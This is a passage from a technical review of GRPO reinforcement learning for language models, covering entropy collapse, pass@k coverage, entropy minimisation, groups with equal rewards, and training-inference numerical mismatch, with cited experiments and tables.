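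This undermines an argument that both Luo and colleagues and Jin and colleagues make, that entropy falls because most sampled tokens are common ones. For entropy to fall, common tokens must also appear disproportionately in correct responses, which is the correlation that Cui and colleagues measured. If the advantages are correct for each token, averaging $\hat A\,\Phi$ over the possible tokens gives exactly $\mathrm{Cov}(\ln p,\ pA)$, so the token-level account and the covariance theorem express the same result.

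The token-level version does make it clearer that the fall in entropy is a small remainder after large opposing effects mostly cancel. Luo and colleagues argue that this remainder shrinks relative to the total as responses get longer. Measurements by Cui and colleagues at the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B are consistent with this cancellation. Using the natural-gradient version, they found an average covariance of 5.654 among the top 0.02% of tokens, compared with 0.003 over all tokens, and they conclude that a few outliers dominate the collapse. But the top half of tokens averaged 0.152, so the bottom half must have averaged about −0.146, nearly cancelling the top half.

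If the balance is that close, a slight change in weighting should tip it. Luo and colleagues found that multiplying the weight of the rarest tokens in correct responses by 1.01 slowed the decline in entropy, while multiplying it by 1.05 made entropy rise steadily. A decline can also reinforce itself, because rare tokens come up less often as entropy falls, leaving fewer updates that could raise it again.

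Luo and colleagues attribute entropy collapse to GRPO giving every token in a response the same advantage, which rewards common tokens along with the rare ones that might have preserved variety. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) also lists this as a cause, along with asymmetric clipping and the KL penalty, and reports that the model becomes more confident in its wrong responses as well. Clipping and the KL penalty can speed up a collapse, but neither is necessary for one. The GRPO baseline in *STARE* had no KL penalty, and clipping had no effect because the baseline made only one update per batch, yet its entropy still fell close to zero within 1,000 steps.

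Shared credit is also a weaker explanation for the fall in entropy than it first appears. By the neutrality identity, giving credit to tokens that had no influence on the outcome makes each update noisier but shouldn't lower entropy on average. Better credit assignment could still leave a positive covariance at the tokens that do affect the outcome.

### Competing correct strategies

The single-token analyses don't explain why a model would abandon one correct method for another. *G2RPO* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by sorting responses to a prompt into strategies and giving each strategy its own logit. A strategy's average logit change is again its probability times its advantage, so this is the covariance theorem's update applied to strategies instead of tokens.

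Let the three probabilities from the example now belong to strategies, with the first two always correct and the third always wrong. The average reward is 0.9, so both correct strategies have an advantage of 0.1. But their logits rise by $0.07\eta$ and $0.02\eta$, because the model uses the first 3.5 times as often. The first strategy gains on the second although it is no better. Rad and colleagues write the share of correct responses that use strategy $j$ as $y_j$ and show that, apart from a factor that sets the speed, it changes at the rate

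$$\frac{dy_j}{d\tau}=y_j\Big(y_j-\sum_k y_k^2\Big)$$

A correct strategy's share grows if it is larger than the sum of squared shares and shrinks if it is smaller. With shares of 60% and 40%, that sum is 52%, so the larger share grows and the smaller one shrinks. Unless there is an exact tie at the start, the most common correct strategy eventually takes over completely. Among wrong strategies, the update instead pushes the most common one down hardest, so the remaining errors spread out evenly.

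In experiments by Rad and colleagues, two models trained with GRPO gave less varied responses. The researchers grouped responses by the similarity of their text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average number of distinct groups of correct responses per problem fell from 2.35 to 1.97, and the chance that two random correct responses belonged to the same group rose from 0.80 to 0.84. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the number of groups fell from 3.36 to 1.45, and the chance of a match rose from 0.47 to 0.81. Token entropy also fell, from 0.76 to 0.49 in the smaller model and from 0.87 to 0.18 in the larger one. Some of the change in grouping may reflect wording instead of method, since Lee and colleagues found that automatic measures often fail to distinguish the two.

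*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) proposes a rival model in which GRPO favors almost no correct strategy over another. Because each batch is a finite sample, the strategies' shares drift randomly until one takes over by chance. In a simulation with three strategies, this took a median of about 4,700 steps with a batch size of 16 and hadn't happened by step 5,000 with a batch size of 64. Under this model, larger batches should preserve variety, whereas in Rad and colleagues' model the most common strategy takes over even without sampling noise.

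The factor $p$ in the logit change is enough to produce this disagreement. Without it, as in natural policy gradient, both correct strategies in the example would gain $0.1\eta$ and their ratio would stay the same. It isn't clear which version better describes a language model, because a language model has no separate logit for each strategy. Two strategies that succeed equally often have equal advantages at the word where they diverge, so the average update there favours neither. The more common one may still gain probability relative to the other indirectly, because the model trains on it more often and so improves at it faster.

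The loss of strategies that Rad and colleagues measured is compatible with both explanations. Repeating the same training run with different random seeds would help distinguish them. If the more common strategy has a built-in advantage, it should become dominant in nearly every run, while under random drift the dominant strategy should often differ from run to run.

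## Whether lost entropy means lost reasoning ability

Researchers often treat entropy collapse as a sign that a model is losing the ability to solve hard problems. They argue that training lowers entropy, that a model with lower entropy tries fewer ways of solving a problem, and that trying fewer ways reduces coverage and limits how good the model can become. The first claim has the most support, since entropy falls in many models under plain GRPO. The second is partly right. Trained models do tend to use fewer methods, but token entropy also falls when a model makes fewer mistakes. The third has the least support, because coverage falls in some training runs but holds steady or rises in others, and a model with almost no entropy can still be accurate.

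### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and a model solves the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.1. Training raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to zero.

| | First problem | Second problem | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| After training | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

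Average accuracy rises by half, but the original model does better once each problem gets three attempts. With 32 attempts, the original model nearly always solves both problems, while the trained model never solves the second. The result depends almost entirely on whether training preserves the rare successes. If the trained model's probability of solving the second problem had fallen to 0.05 instead of zero, its pass@32 would be 0.90.

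A loss like this could also limit further training, because GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every response fails. *POPE* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which the model gets more reliable on easy problems and stops learning on hard ones. This is the main reason to expect a lower limit on what further training can achieve, in addition to lower coverage.

### Base models that overtake trained ones

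In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to GRPO-trained versions of the same models. They also tested two programming models and one that reasons about images. Each model got up to 128 attempts at each problem on the larger mathematics benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the smaller ones.

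The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the original Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

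With so many attempts, a model might reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. They found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them.

They also followed one GRPO run of Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, with 2,000 problems for training and 821 for testing.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
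|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the loss in coverage came late in training. In the first 150 steps, test accuracy rose by 15 points and coverage fell by less than one. Over the next 300 steps, test accuracy rose by only three points and coverage fell by more than four, while accuracy on the training problems kept climbing. That pattern looks a lot like overfitting. But training doesn't always reduce coverage: of the six algorithms compared, REINFORCE++ ended with slightly higher coverage than the original model on the training problems, the test problems and MATH500.

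Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found the same timing when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They explain this with the formula for pass@k. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost 1. More practice on it can't raise coverage, but it can still move probability away from less common solutions. Most updates in ordinary training are on problems like this.

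A fall in total coverage can therefore hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable, although the model lost a larger number that it could solve before. Some of these changes must be due to chance. A model with a one-in-a-thousand success rate fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so a problem can switch between unsolved and solved with no change in the model. Their other experiment is more convincing. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled responses were wrong, which plain GRPO can't learn from, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

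### Whether training can add abilities

In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (October 2025), Yao, Yu and colleagues argued that both sides are right about different stages of training: coverage shrinks at first, then expands if training continues long enough. Their example has three possible actions. The first is common and earns a reward, the second is rare and earns a larger reward, and the third earns nothing. Early in training, the common action gains probability from the unrewarded one, while the model samples the rare action so seldom that its probability barely changes. Once the common action dominates, the average reward is close to that action's reward. The rare action then scores above average whenever the model samples it, and it gradually takes over.

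The second stage happens only because the rare action gets a higher reward. If the verifier gives every correct answer a 1, a rare correct method has no advantage over a common one that always works. The example could describe a model switching to a more reliable method, but it doesn't show how a model would learn to solve a problem when all its usual methods fail.

Long training runs provide more direct evidence. Yao and colleagues report that ProRL's developers argue that most studies stop after a few hundred steps, before new abilities have time to develop. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL extended what its starting model could do on puzzles with letter-shaped figures, where that model had done poorly. *RL Grokking Recipe* also reports its own experiment with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on synthetic problems that require unfamiliar strategies. Before training, the model solved none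 of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning in several stages on 742 similar problems, it solved all of them. The staging was probably essential, because an all-or-nothing reward would have given almost no signal at the start.

*AuXSpec* (2026), a newer example, trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. The trained model solved more test problems than its starting model at every number of attempts, reaching 96.3% against 85.7% at 256 attempts. It solved 33 problems that the starting model never did, while the starting model solved only one that the trained model didn't. The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the starting model might eventually solve some of the 33, but the trained model's lead at high numbers of attempts is still the opposite of the pattern in mathematics.

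Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, came to a much less favourable conclusion after comparing 20 released models with their starting models, all of which had already learned to reason at length. Yang took the problems that a starting model got wrong in all eight attempts and measured the trained model's score on them. Because eight failures can be bad luck, Yang then subtracted the same quantity with the two models swapped. The net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Yang also resampled or read 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and confirmed about five of these wins.

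Most of the improvement came from other sources. Where the token limit had cut off many of the starting model's answers, the trained models improved mainly by finishing within the limit. This accounted for all of the physics gain for ProRL v2, a later model from the same project. Where the starting models already finished, the trained ones were right more often on problems that both could solve. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) likewise finds that later training makes models succeed more often on problems already within reach, without expanding the set of problems they solve.

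*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has evidence for both views. Through training, a small Qwen model learned to answer 29 GSM8K problems it had previously got wrong, but its starting version could already solve all of them within 64 attempts. This test is lenient because GSM8K is easy and the study chose each problem based on a single wrong answer. In another experiment, the study continued training for 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau, and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even with formatting errors forgiven. However, higher accuracy could also come from using existing abilities more reliably.

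The results may conflict mostly because the starting models had different amounts of earlier training on the tasks. Modern base models are trained on a great deal of mathematics and occasionally solve even hard competition problems, so reinforcement learning can make these rare successes more common. They have probably been trained on far fewer formal program specifications. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. It applied reinforcement learning to base models partway through pretraining, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. It concludes that whether reinforcement learning expands a model's abilities or only sharpens them depends on the model's earlier training.

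New abilities may also consist of familiar steps in new combinations. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models trained on the number puzzle Countdown went on to solve puzzles with more numbers and with structures not seen in training. This fits with Yang's analysis of individual steps. Nine out of ten randomly sampled steps that seemed new in the trained models' solutions also appeared somewhere in the starting models' output.

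Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that training on tasks with many rounds of interaction might produce new abilities. *KARL* (2026), which trained a search agent, offers some support. Of the questions that took the longest searches and that the starting model failed in all 16 attempts, the trained agent solved over 20% at least some of the time. But 16 attempts are too few to show that the starting model couldn't solve those questions.

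### Whether entropy is the cause

Yue and colleagues concluded that when coverage falls, lost entropy is only part of the cause. They raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the original model's, which improved its coverage slightly but left it below the original's. A higher temperature adds randomness everywhere, including to spelling and arithmetic, so it can restore entropy without bringing back the solution methods that the model has stopped using.

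*EEPO* (2025) links the loss of entropy to poor generalisation. It trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on hard problems from MATH, and entropy dropped sharply within the first few steps even though the objective included an entropy bonus. Accuracy on the MATH test set kept rising, while accuracy on the AMC 2023 competition problems fell. *EEPO* attributes the fall to lost exploration, but overfitting from too much training would produce the same curves. The model still finished at 30.3% on AMC 2023, up from 20.0% before training, so it lost only part of what it had gained. Better evidence that entropy played a role is that a stronger entropy bonus raised the AMC 2023 figure to 37.5%, and clip-higher raised it to 40.0%.

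Part of the difficulty is that total entropy mixes useful variety with useless variety. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* separates them with an identity for the entropy of whole responses. If $p$ is the probability of a correct response, then

$$H=h(p)+p\,H_{\text{correct}}+(1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $h(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is the uncertainty about whether the response will be right, and the other two entropies measure the variety among correct and wrong responses.

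Suppose a model is right half the time, using two methods equally often, and otherwise makes one of eight equally likely mistakes. Its entropy is 0.69 + 0.35 + 1.04 = 2.08 nats. If training removes all the mistakes and keeps both methods, the model only improves, but its entropy falls by two-thirds, to 0.69 nats. If training instead removes one method and keeps all the mistakes, the model gains nothing and is still right only half the time, but its entropy falls only to 1.73 nats.

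Real models behave somewhat like this. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* describes Qwen2.5 models of two sizes, each trained with six algorithms. In all 12 cases, wrong responses had higher token entropy than correct ones, and the difference was still clear in ten cases when comparing responses to the same questions. So a model's average entropy tends to fall as it makes fewer mistakes, even if it keeps all of its correct methods.

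The same study has the most direct test of whether a model needs entropy. GTPO, the algorithm that drove entropy close to zero, stayed accurate but did much worse on coverage. The last column of the table shows how much of its original variety of correct methods each model kept, according to an automated judge checked against human labels.

| Model | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 pass@64 | Variety of methods kept |
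|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 48.6% | 92.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| KL-Cov | 62.6% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| KL-Cov | 68.6% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

GTPO's accuracy was within three points of GRPO's at both sizes, but its pass@64 was lower by 7.4 points on the smaller model and 3.4 on the larger. Losing nearly all entropy therefore had little effect on accuracy but noticeably reduced coverage. Keeping more entropy didn't reliably improve accuracy. On the smaller model, KL-Cov, which Cui and colleagues designed to slow entropy loss, kept more entropy late in training but scored slightly below GRPO on MATH500.

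The variety of methods correlated more closely with coverage. Its rank correlation with pass@64 was 0.81 across six algorithms on the smaller model and 1.00 across five on the larger, where one run had broken down. These correlations are based on very few points, with a single run of each algorithm, and *Not All Entropy Is Equal* calls the association exploratory. By contrast, Lee and colleagues' GRPO models used fewer methods but solved more problems within 32 attempts.

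Entropy can also collapse without reducing coverage. When Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, entropy fell rapidly, but pass@256 stayed at 97.5% on AMC 2023 and 46.7% on AIME 2025, and rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on AIME 2024. A variant that learned only from below-average responses ended with more entropy than the original model, matched GRPO's coverage on AIME 2024, and reached 66.7% on AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 gap is six problems out of 30, which is suggestive but weak evidence for a general rule.

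### Lowering entropy on purpose

Training a model to have lower entropy can improve its reasoning, which suggests that low entropy is not harmful in itself. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward that rose as the model's token entropy fell and did not use correct answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.9% to 42.9%, compared with 42.1% for GRPO with correct answers. They also lowered entropy without training, by adjusting the logits as the model wrote, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 40.5% to 42.0%.

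Their explanation is that a capable model is more likely to be right when it is confident, so training it to concentrate on its most probable answers removes more wrong answers than right ones. The method should then fail on a model whose confidence is a poor guide to correctness. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did gain very little, rising from 40.6% to 41.0% on MATH500, while RLOO with correct answers raised it to 52.0%.

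Other groups have had similar results. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* minimised uncertainty about the meaning of responses instead of their wording, and raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 33.7% to 51.6% on mathematics. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* needed only one unlabelled example and about ten gradient steps. It pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on strictly decontaminated data, so the model was unlikely to be simply recalling benchmark answers.

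Some of these gains have little to do with reasoning. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) notes that Qwen2.5-Math models often start with very low scores because they follow instructions badly, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses an experiment in which the opposite treatment, rewarding higher entropy with no reward for correctness, improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 27.4% on MATH500. If both raising and lowering entropy help, a higher score on these models is weak evidence for either. The studies also report accuracy but not coverage, so the models may have lost rare solutions during training.

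The improvement doesn't last, either. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five rewards based on the model's confidence or on agreement among its answers. In nearly every setting accuracy rose and then fell, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Only training sets of up to 128 problems avoided this. When they trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, its most likely answer changed between right and wrong on only three. On the rest, it became more confident in the answer it already rated most likely. The two rewards based directly on entropy eventually produced repetitive text, which has low entropy because each repeated token is easy to predict.

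## Other ways GRPO training breaks down

A model can still be accurate after its entropy collapses. In a training collapse, by contrast, reward or accuracy falls suddenly and doesn't recover, and entropy may rise or fall. Researchers have traced such collapses to rounding differences between the sampling and training software, and to updates that make correct responses less likely. Groups in which every response gets the same score mainly waste computation, though they may also make training less stable.

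### Groups with equal scores

GRPO gets no gradient from a group whose responses all score the same. If each of the $G$ responses is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, this happens with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | 8 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| 90% | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
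| 99% | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

The formula is symmetric, so a problem the model solves 10% of the time gives the same figures as one it solves 90% of the time. Larger groups help, but each extra response takes computing time.

The training signal also weakens as a group gets closer to all correct or all wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO's update on a prompt with $k$ correct responses out of $G$ is the average gradient of the correct responses minus that of the wrong ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. For a group of eight, this factor is 0.50 with four correct responses, 0.33 with seven and zero with eight. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, so its factor is the square of GRPO's, or 0.25, 0.11 and zero, which gives nearly solved problems even less weight. The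 paper also derives that a group needs about five responses at a success rate of 50%, 14 at 90% and 126 at 99% to come within 10% of the gradient of a very large group.

Equal scores are common. In a standard GRPO run on MATH with eight responses per prompt, *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9,922 of 16,882 training steps, or 59%. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. If every problem had the same success rate, it would have to be about 94% to produce this many equal scores, so the data probably mixed very easy problems with very hard ones.

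These steps contained more than 46 million tokens. If each step used a single group of eight responses, that is about 580 tokens per response, a plausible length for MATH, so a "step" here is probably one prompt. Most GRPO runs average each update over dozens or hundreds of prompts, and the other prompts in the batch would still provide a gradient. The 59% is therefore better read as wasted computation than as the share of updates that provided no learning signal.

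Entropy collapse can make the problem worse. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compares Qwen models trained for 1.0 and 5.8 passes over supervised examples before GRPO. The overtrained model started with lower entropy, and by the paper's measure the gap grew from 4.3-fold at step 10 to 12.3-fold by step 400. The paper describes a loop in which low entropy makes the eight responses nearly identical, identical responses get identical scores, and identical scores leave almost no gradient to move the model out of this state. A DeepSeek model given the same training never entered the loop, and its reward variance stayed at 0.20 to 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25. Scores can also be equal when entropy is high, since eight very different correct solutions all score the same.

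Several methods work around groups whose rewards are all equal. DAPO discards these groups and samples more prompts. When 59% of groups have equal rewards, it must sample about 2.4 prompts for each one it keeps. Yu, Li and colleagues also describe GRESO, which tries to predict and skip uninformative prompts, and RL-ZVP, which computes an advantage from token entropy when the rewards are equal.

This problem only affects methods that compute their baseline from the group, such as GRPO, RLOO and DAPO. In PPO, if the value model predicts a reward of 0.9 for an easy problem, a correct response has an advantage of 0.1 even if every other response is also correct.

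### Training-inference mismatch

Most developers generate rollouts with a program built for fast sampling, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another, such as PyTorch's FSDP. Although both programs load the same weights, they give tokens different probabilities because they do the arithmetic in different orders, which changes how the numbers are rounded.

BF16, the usual number format for training, can't represent any value between 1 and about 1.0078, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1 after rounding, and adding another 0.003 gives 1 again. But adding the two 0.003s first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives about 1.0078. A large network does billions of additions per token, and the two programs group them differently, so their results can differ.

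In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the resulting differences in log-probability were small on average, but for a few tokens they were close to 1, which means one program's probability was about 2.7 times the other's. In one response, the two programs gave the highest probability to different next tokens.

Small errors can compound over a long response, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the two programs' probabilities differ by a factor of 1.001 at each of 10,000 tokens, the factor for the whole response is

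$$1.001^{10{,}000}\approx 22{,}000$$

This assumes that every error is in the same direction. If errors were equally likely to go up or down, they would mostly cancel, and the overall factor would typically be within about 10% of 1. Real errors cancel less completely. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the mismatch over whole responses grew with their length in BF16.

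Rollouts that are supposed to be on-policy therefore come from a slightly different policy, which biases the gradient. GRPO's importance ratio doesn't normally correct for this, because the training software usually recomputes the old probabilities itself instead of using the sampler's. The mismatch is also a problem after training, because users run the model on sampling software, but the weights were optimised for the training software's slightly different probabilities.

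### Rounding errors or oversized updates

Qi and colleagues argue that BF16 is the root cause. They propose FP16, an older format that also uses 16 bits but spaces neighbouring numbers one-eighth as far apart. Its disadvantage is a much narrower range, with a maximum of about 65,500. In their measurements, switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

The test used 1,460 MATH problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should reach nearly 100% on these problems, so a failure can't be explained by problems the model was unable to solve. Some BF16 runs used a correction that weights each token, or each whole response, by its training probability divided by its sampling probability. The two figures in each pair come from different training frameworks.

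| Method | Format | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73%, 84% | collapsed |
| GRPO with capped token weights | BF16 | 82%, 88% | collapsed |
| GRPO with whole-response weights | BF16 | 95% | stable but slow |
| Plain policy gradient with whole-response weights | FP16 | 99% | stable |

With FP16, the differences between algorithms almost disappeared. Another experiment kept BF16 for training but ran the sampler in the more precise 32-bit format. That also prevented collapse, although sampling took nearly three times as long. The number format made little difference to the untrained model's accuracy, so FP16 probably helps because the sampler and the training program agree better, not because the model reasons better with it.

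Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, dispute that this is mainly a precision problem. Their run with Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed at around step 300, just as the mismatch began to grow, and it collapsed similarly with FP16. The gradient had also been growing. The useful part of the gradient should shrink as a model fits its training data, so they interpret the growth as noise. When they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its original value, the mismatch stayed low. They suggest that noisy updates push the weights into regions where rounding errors affect the output more.

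A lower learning rate helps with noise because, for small steps, progress is roughly proportional to the learning rate, while the damage from noise is proportional to its square. Cutting the rate to a tenth therefore cuts progress per step to a tenth but noise damage to a hundredth. To avoid slowing the whole run, Zhang and colleagues start at the full rate and lower it only after average response length suddenly jumps. They also prove that the gradient error from mismatch is at most proportional to the square of the response length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold.

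In the 4-billion-parameter model, the jump came at around step 110. Halving the learning rate every 125 or 204 steps prevented collapse, while halving it every 250 steps only delayed the collapse. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the jump came at step 90 and an interval of 160 steps worked best. The recommended interval, 1.8 times the step at which the jump occurs, is therefore based on two models from one family. These runs used RLOO's advantages instead of GRPO's and made one update per batch, so the failure can occur without GRPO's normalisation or repeated updates on old rollouts.

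The best evidence on the cause comes from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, which built a sampler called VeXact whose probabilities match the training software's bit for bit. Comparing it with vLLM isolates the effect of the mismatch. When the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained with REINFORCE, the vLLM run began to deteriorate after step 280, with training reward falling from 0.574 to 0.255 and the AIME 2024 score from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same training reached a reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534.

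GRPO with a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave a similar result. The training reward stayed at around 0.93 with VeXact. With the standard vLLM setup, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to nearly zero after about step 1,665. VeXact runs with two other random seeds also stayed stable.

So numerical mismatch is enough to cause a collapse, at least in these settings. Zhang and colleagues could still be right about the learning rate. If mismatch corrupts the updates and the corrupted updates increase the mismatch, either removing the rounding differences or shrinking the updates could stop this feedback loop. Their failed FP16 run shows that FP16 isn't a dependable fix, but it doesn't show that precision is irrelevant, because FP16 only reduces the mismatch.

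### Correcting the mismatch

An exact match slows the sampler because it has to give up some of its speed optimisations, so most developers correct for the mismatch instead. One correction is to put the sampler's own probability in the denominator of the importance ratio. In the VeXact study this avoided a complete collapse, but reward still fell to about 0.4. The likely reason is that the gradient is still computed from the training software's probabilities, and a change that makes a token more likely there may not do so in the sampler. In the first ten steps of a GSM8K run, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the sign of their advantage, compared with none under VeXact.

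Combining capped token weighting with a rule that discards any response whose total mismatch is too large came close to VeXact's results. However, the study could judge these settings against VeXact, and most developers don't have that reference.

Mismatch is worst in mixture-of-experts models. At each layer, a router picks the few experts with the highest scores, so a tiny rounding difference can send a token to different experts and change the rest of the computation. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the differences were small and bounded in a dense model, but that a mixture-of-experts model had a few very large ones. Weighting tokens by the exact ratio removes the bias, but the few tokens with very large differences can then dominate the update. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, exact weighting raised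 the theoretical upper bound on the gradient's error to more than 20 times its value without weighting.

A fixed cap controls this, but it falls mostly on tokens the model is unsure of. If $p$ is a token's training probability and the training software's odds for it are $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the sampler's, its weight is

$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

If the two programs' odds for each token differ by a factor of three, a token with $p$ = 0.9 gets a weight of 1.2, and one with $p$ = 0.1 gets 2.8. A cap of 2 cuts only the second weight, even though the odds differ by the same factor for both tokens. Yu, Zhao and colleagues set the cap at $1+2.3(1-p)$, which is 1.23 for the first token and 3.07 for the second, so it cuts neither weight. They call this calibrated importance sampling.

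They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K with each correction, using three random seeds, and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Exact token weights | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
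| Fixed cap on token weights | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

FP16 did barely better than no correction, a much smaller gain than Qi and colleagues found. But the uncorrected runs here didn't collapse, so this experiment measures small differences in accuracy and is weak evidence about whether FP16 prevents a breakdown. GSM8K solutions are also short, so errors have fewer tokens over which to build up.

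A badly chosen correction can also do more harm than the mismatch. Lowering the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 on the smallest model reduced average accuracy to 8.9%, far below its level before training. The evidence on which correction works best is conflicting. Capped token weights failed for Qi and colleagues, but they were the only reweighting method Zhang and colleagues tried that prevented collapse.

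Part of the conflict may come from treating different problems as one. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) distinguish mismatch caused by rounding differences from mismatch caused by the stale weights of asynchronous training. They found that a correction can stabilise training against one but fail against the other. With stale weights, some runs collapsed despite corrections to individual tokens, and periodically resynchronising the weights prevented the collapse.

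Any policy-gradient method that samples with one program and trains with another can have a mismatch between the token probabilities the two programs compute. This mismatch has accompanied training collapses with REINFORCE, GRPO and RLOO's advantage estimates. Evolution strategies avoid it because they don't compute a gradient through the network, so they don't need a second set of token probabilities.

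### Likelihood displacement in tool-using agents

GRPO can also collapse because updates meant to make correct responses more likely make them less likely. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, call this lazy likelihood displacement. They measure the log-probability of a correct response before and after an update, and say displacement has occurred if it falls or hardly rises. Researchers had already described likelihood displacement in training on human preferences and in GRPO without tools.

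In Search-R1, a model answers questions by writing search queries, reading the results, and then searching again or answering. GRPO is prone to collapse in this setting, while PPO is comparatively stable.

Displacement can happen because all responses share the same weights. When GRPO lowers the probability of a wrong response, it also lowers the probability of any correct response that the network represents in a similar way. The update is larger when the wrong response was already unlikely, because the change in a sampled token's logit is proportional to $1-p$. The logit of a sampled token with probability 0.1 changes nine times as much as that of one with probability 0.9.

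Search agents meet both conditions. A wrong response often begins with a good query. By step 140 of training, the first query in about 60% of wrong responses found the same documents as the first query in a correct one. GRPO still gives that query the same negative advantage as the rest of the response. The search results also contain text that the model would not have written, and the model assigns lower probabilities to the words it generates after them.

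If all the responses in a group began with the same query, their advantages would sum to zero and their effects on it would cancel, so overlap alone wouldn't cause displacement. The queries must differ somewhat, with the wrong responses having a larger effect because they are less likely.

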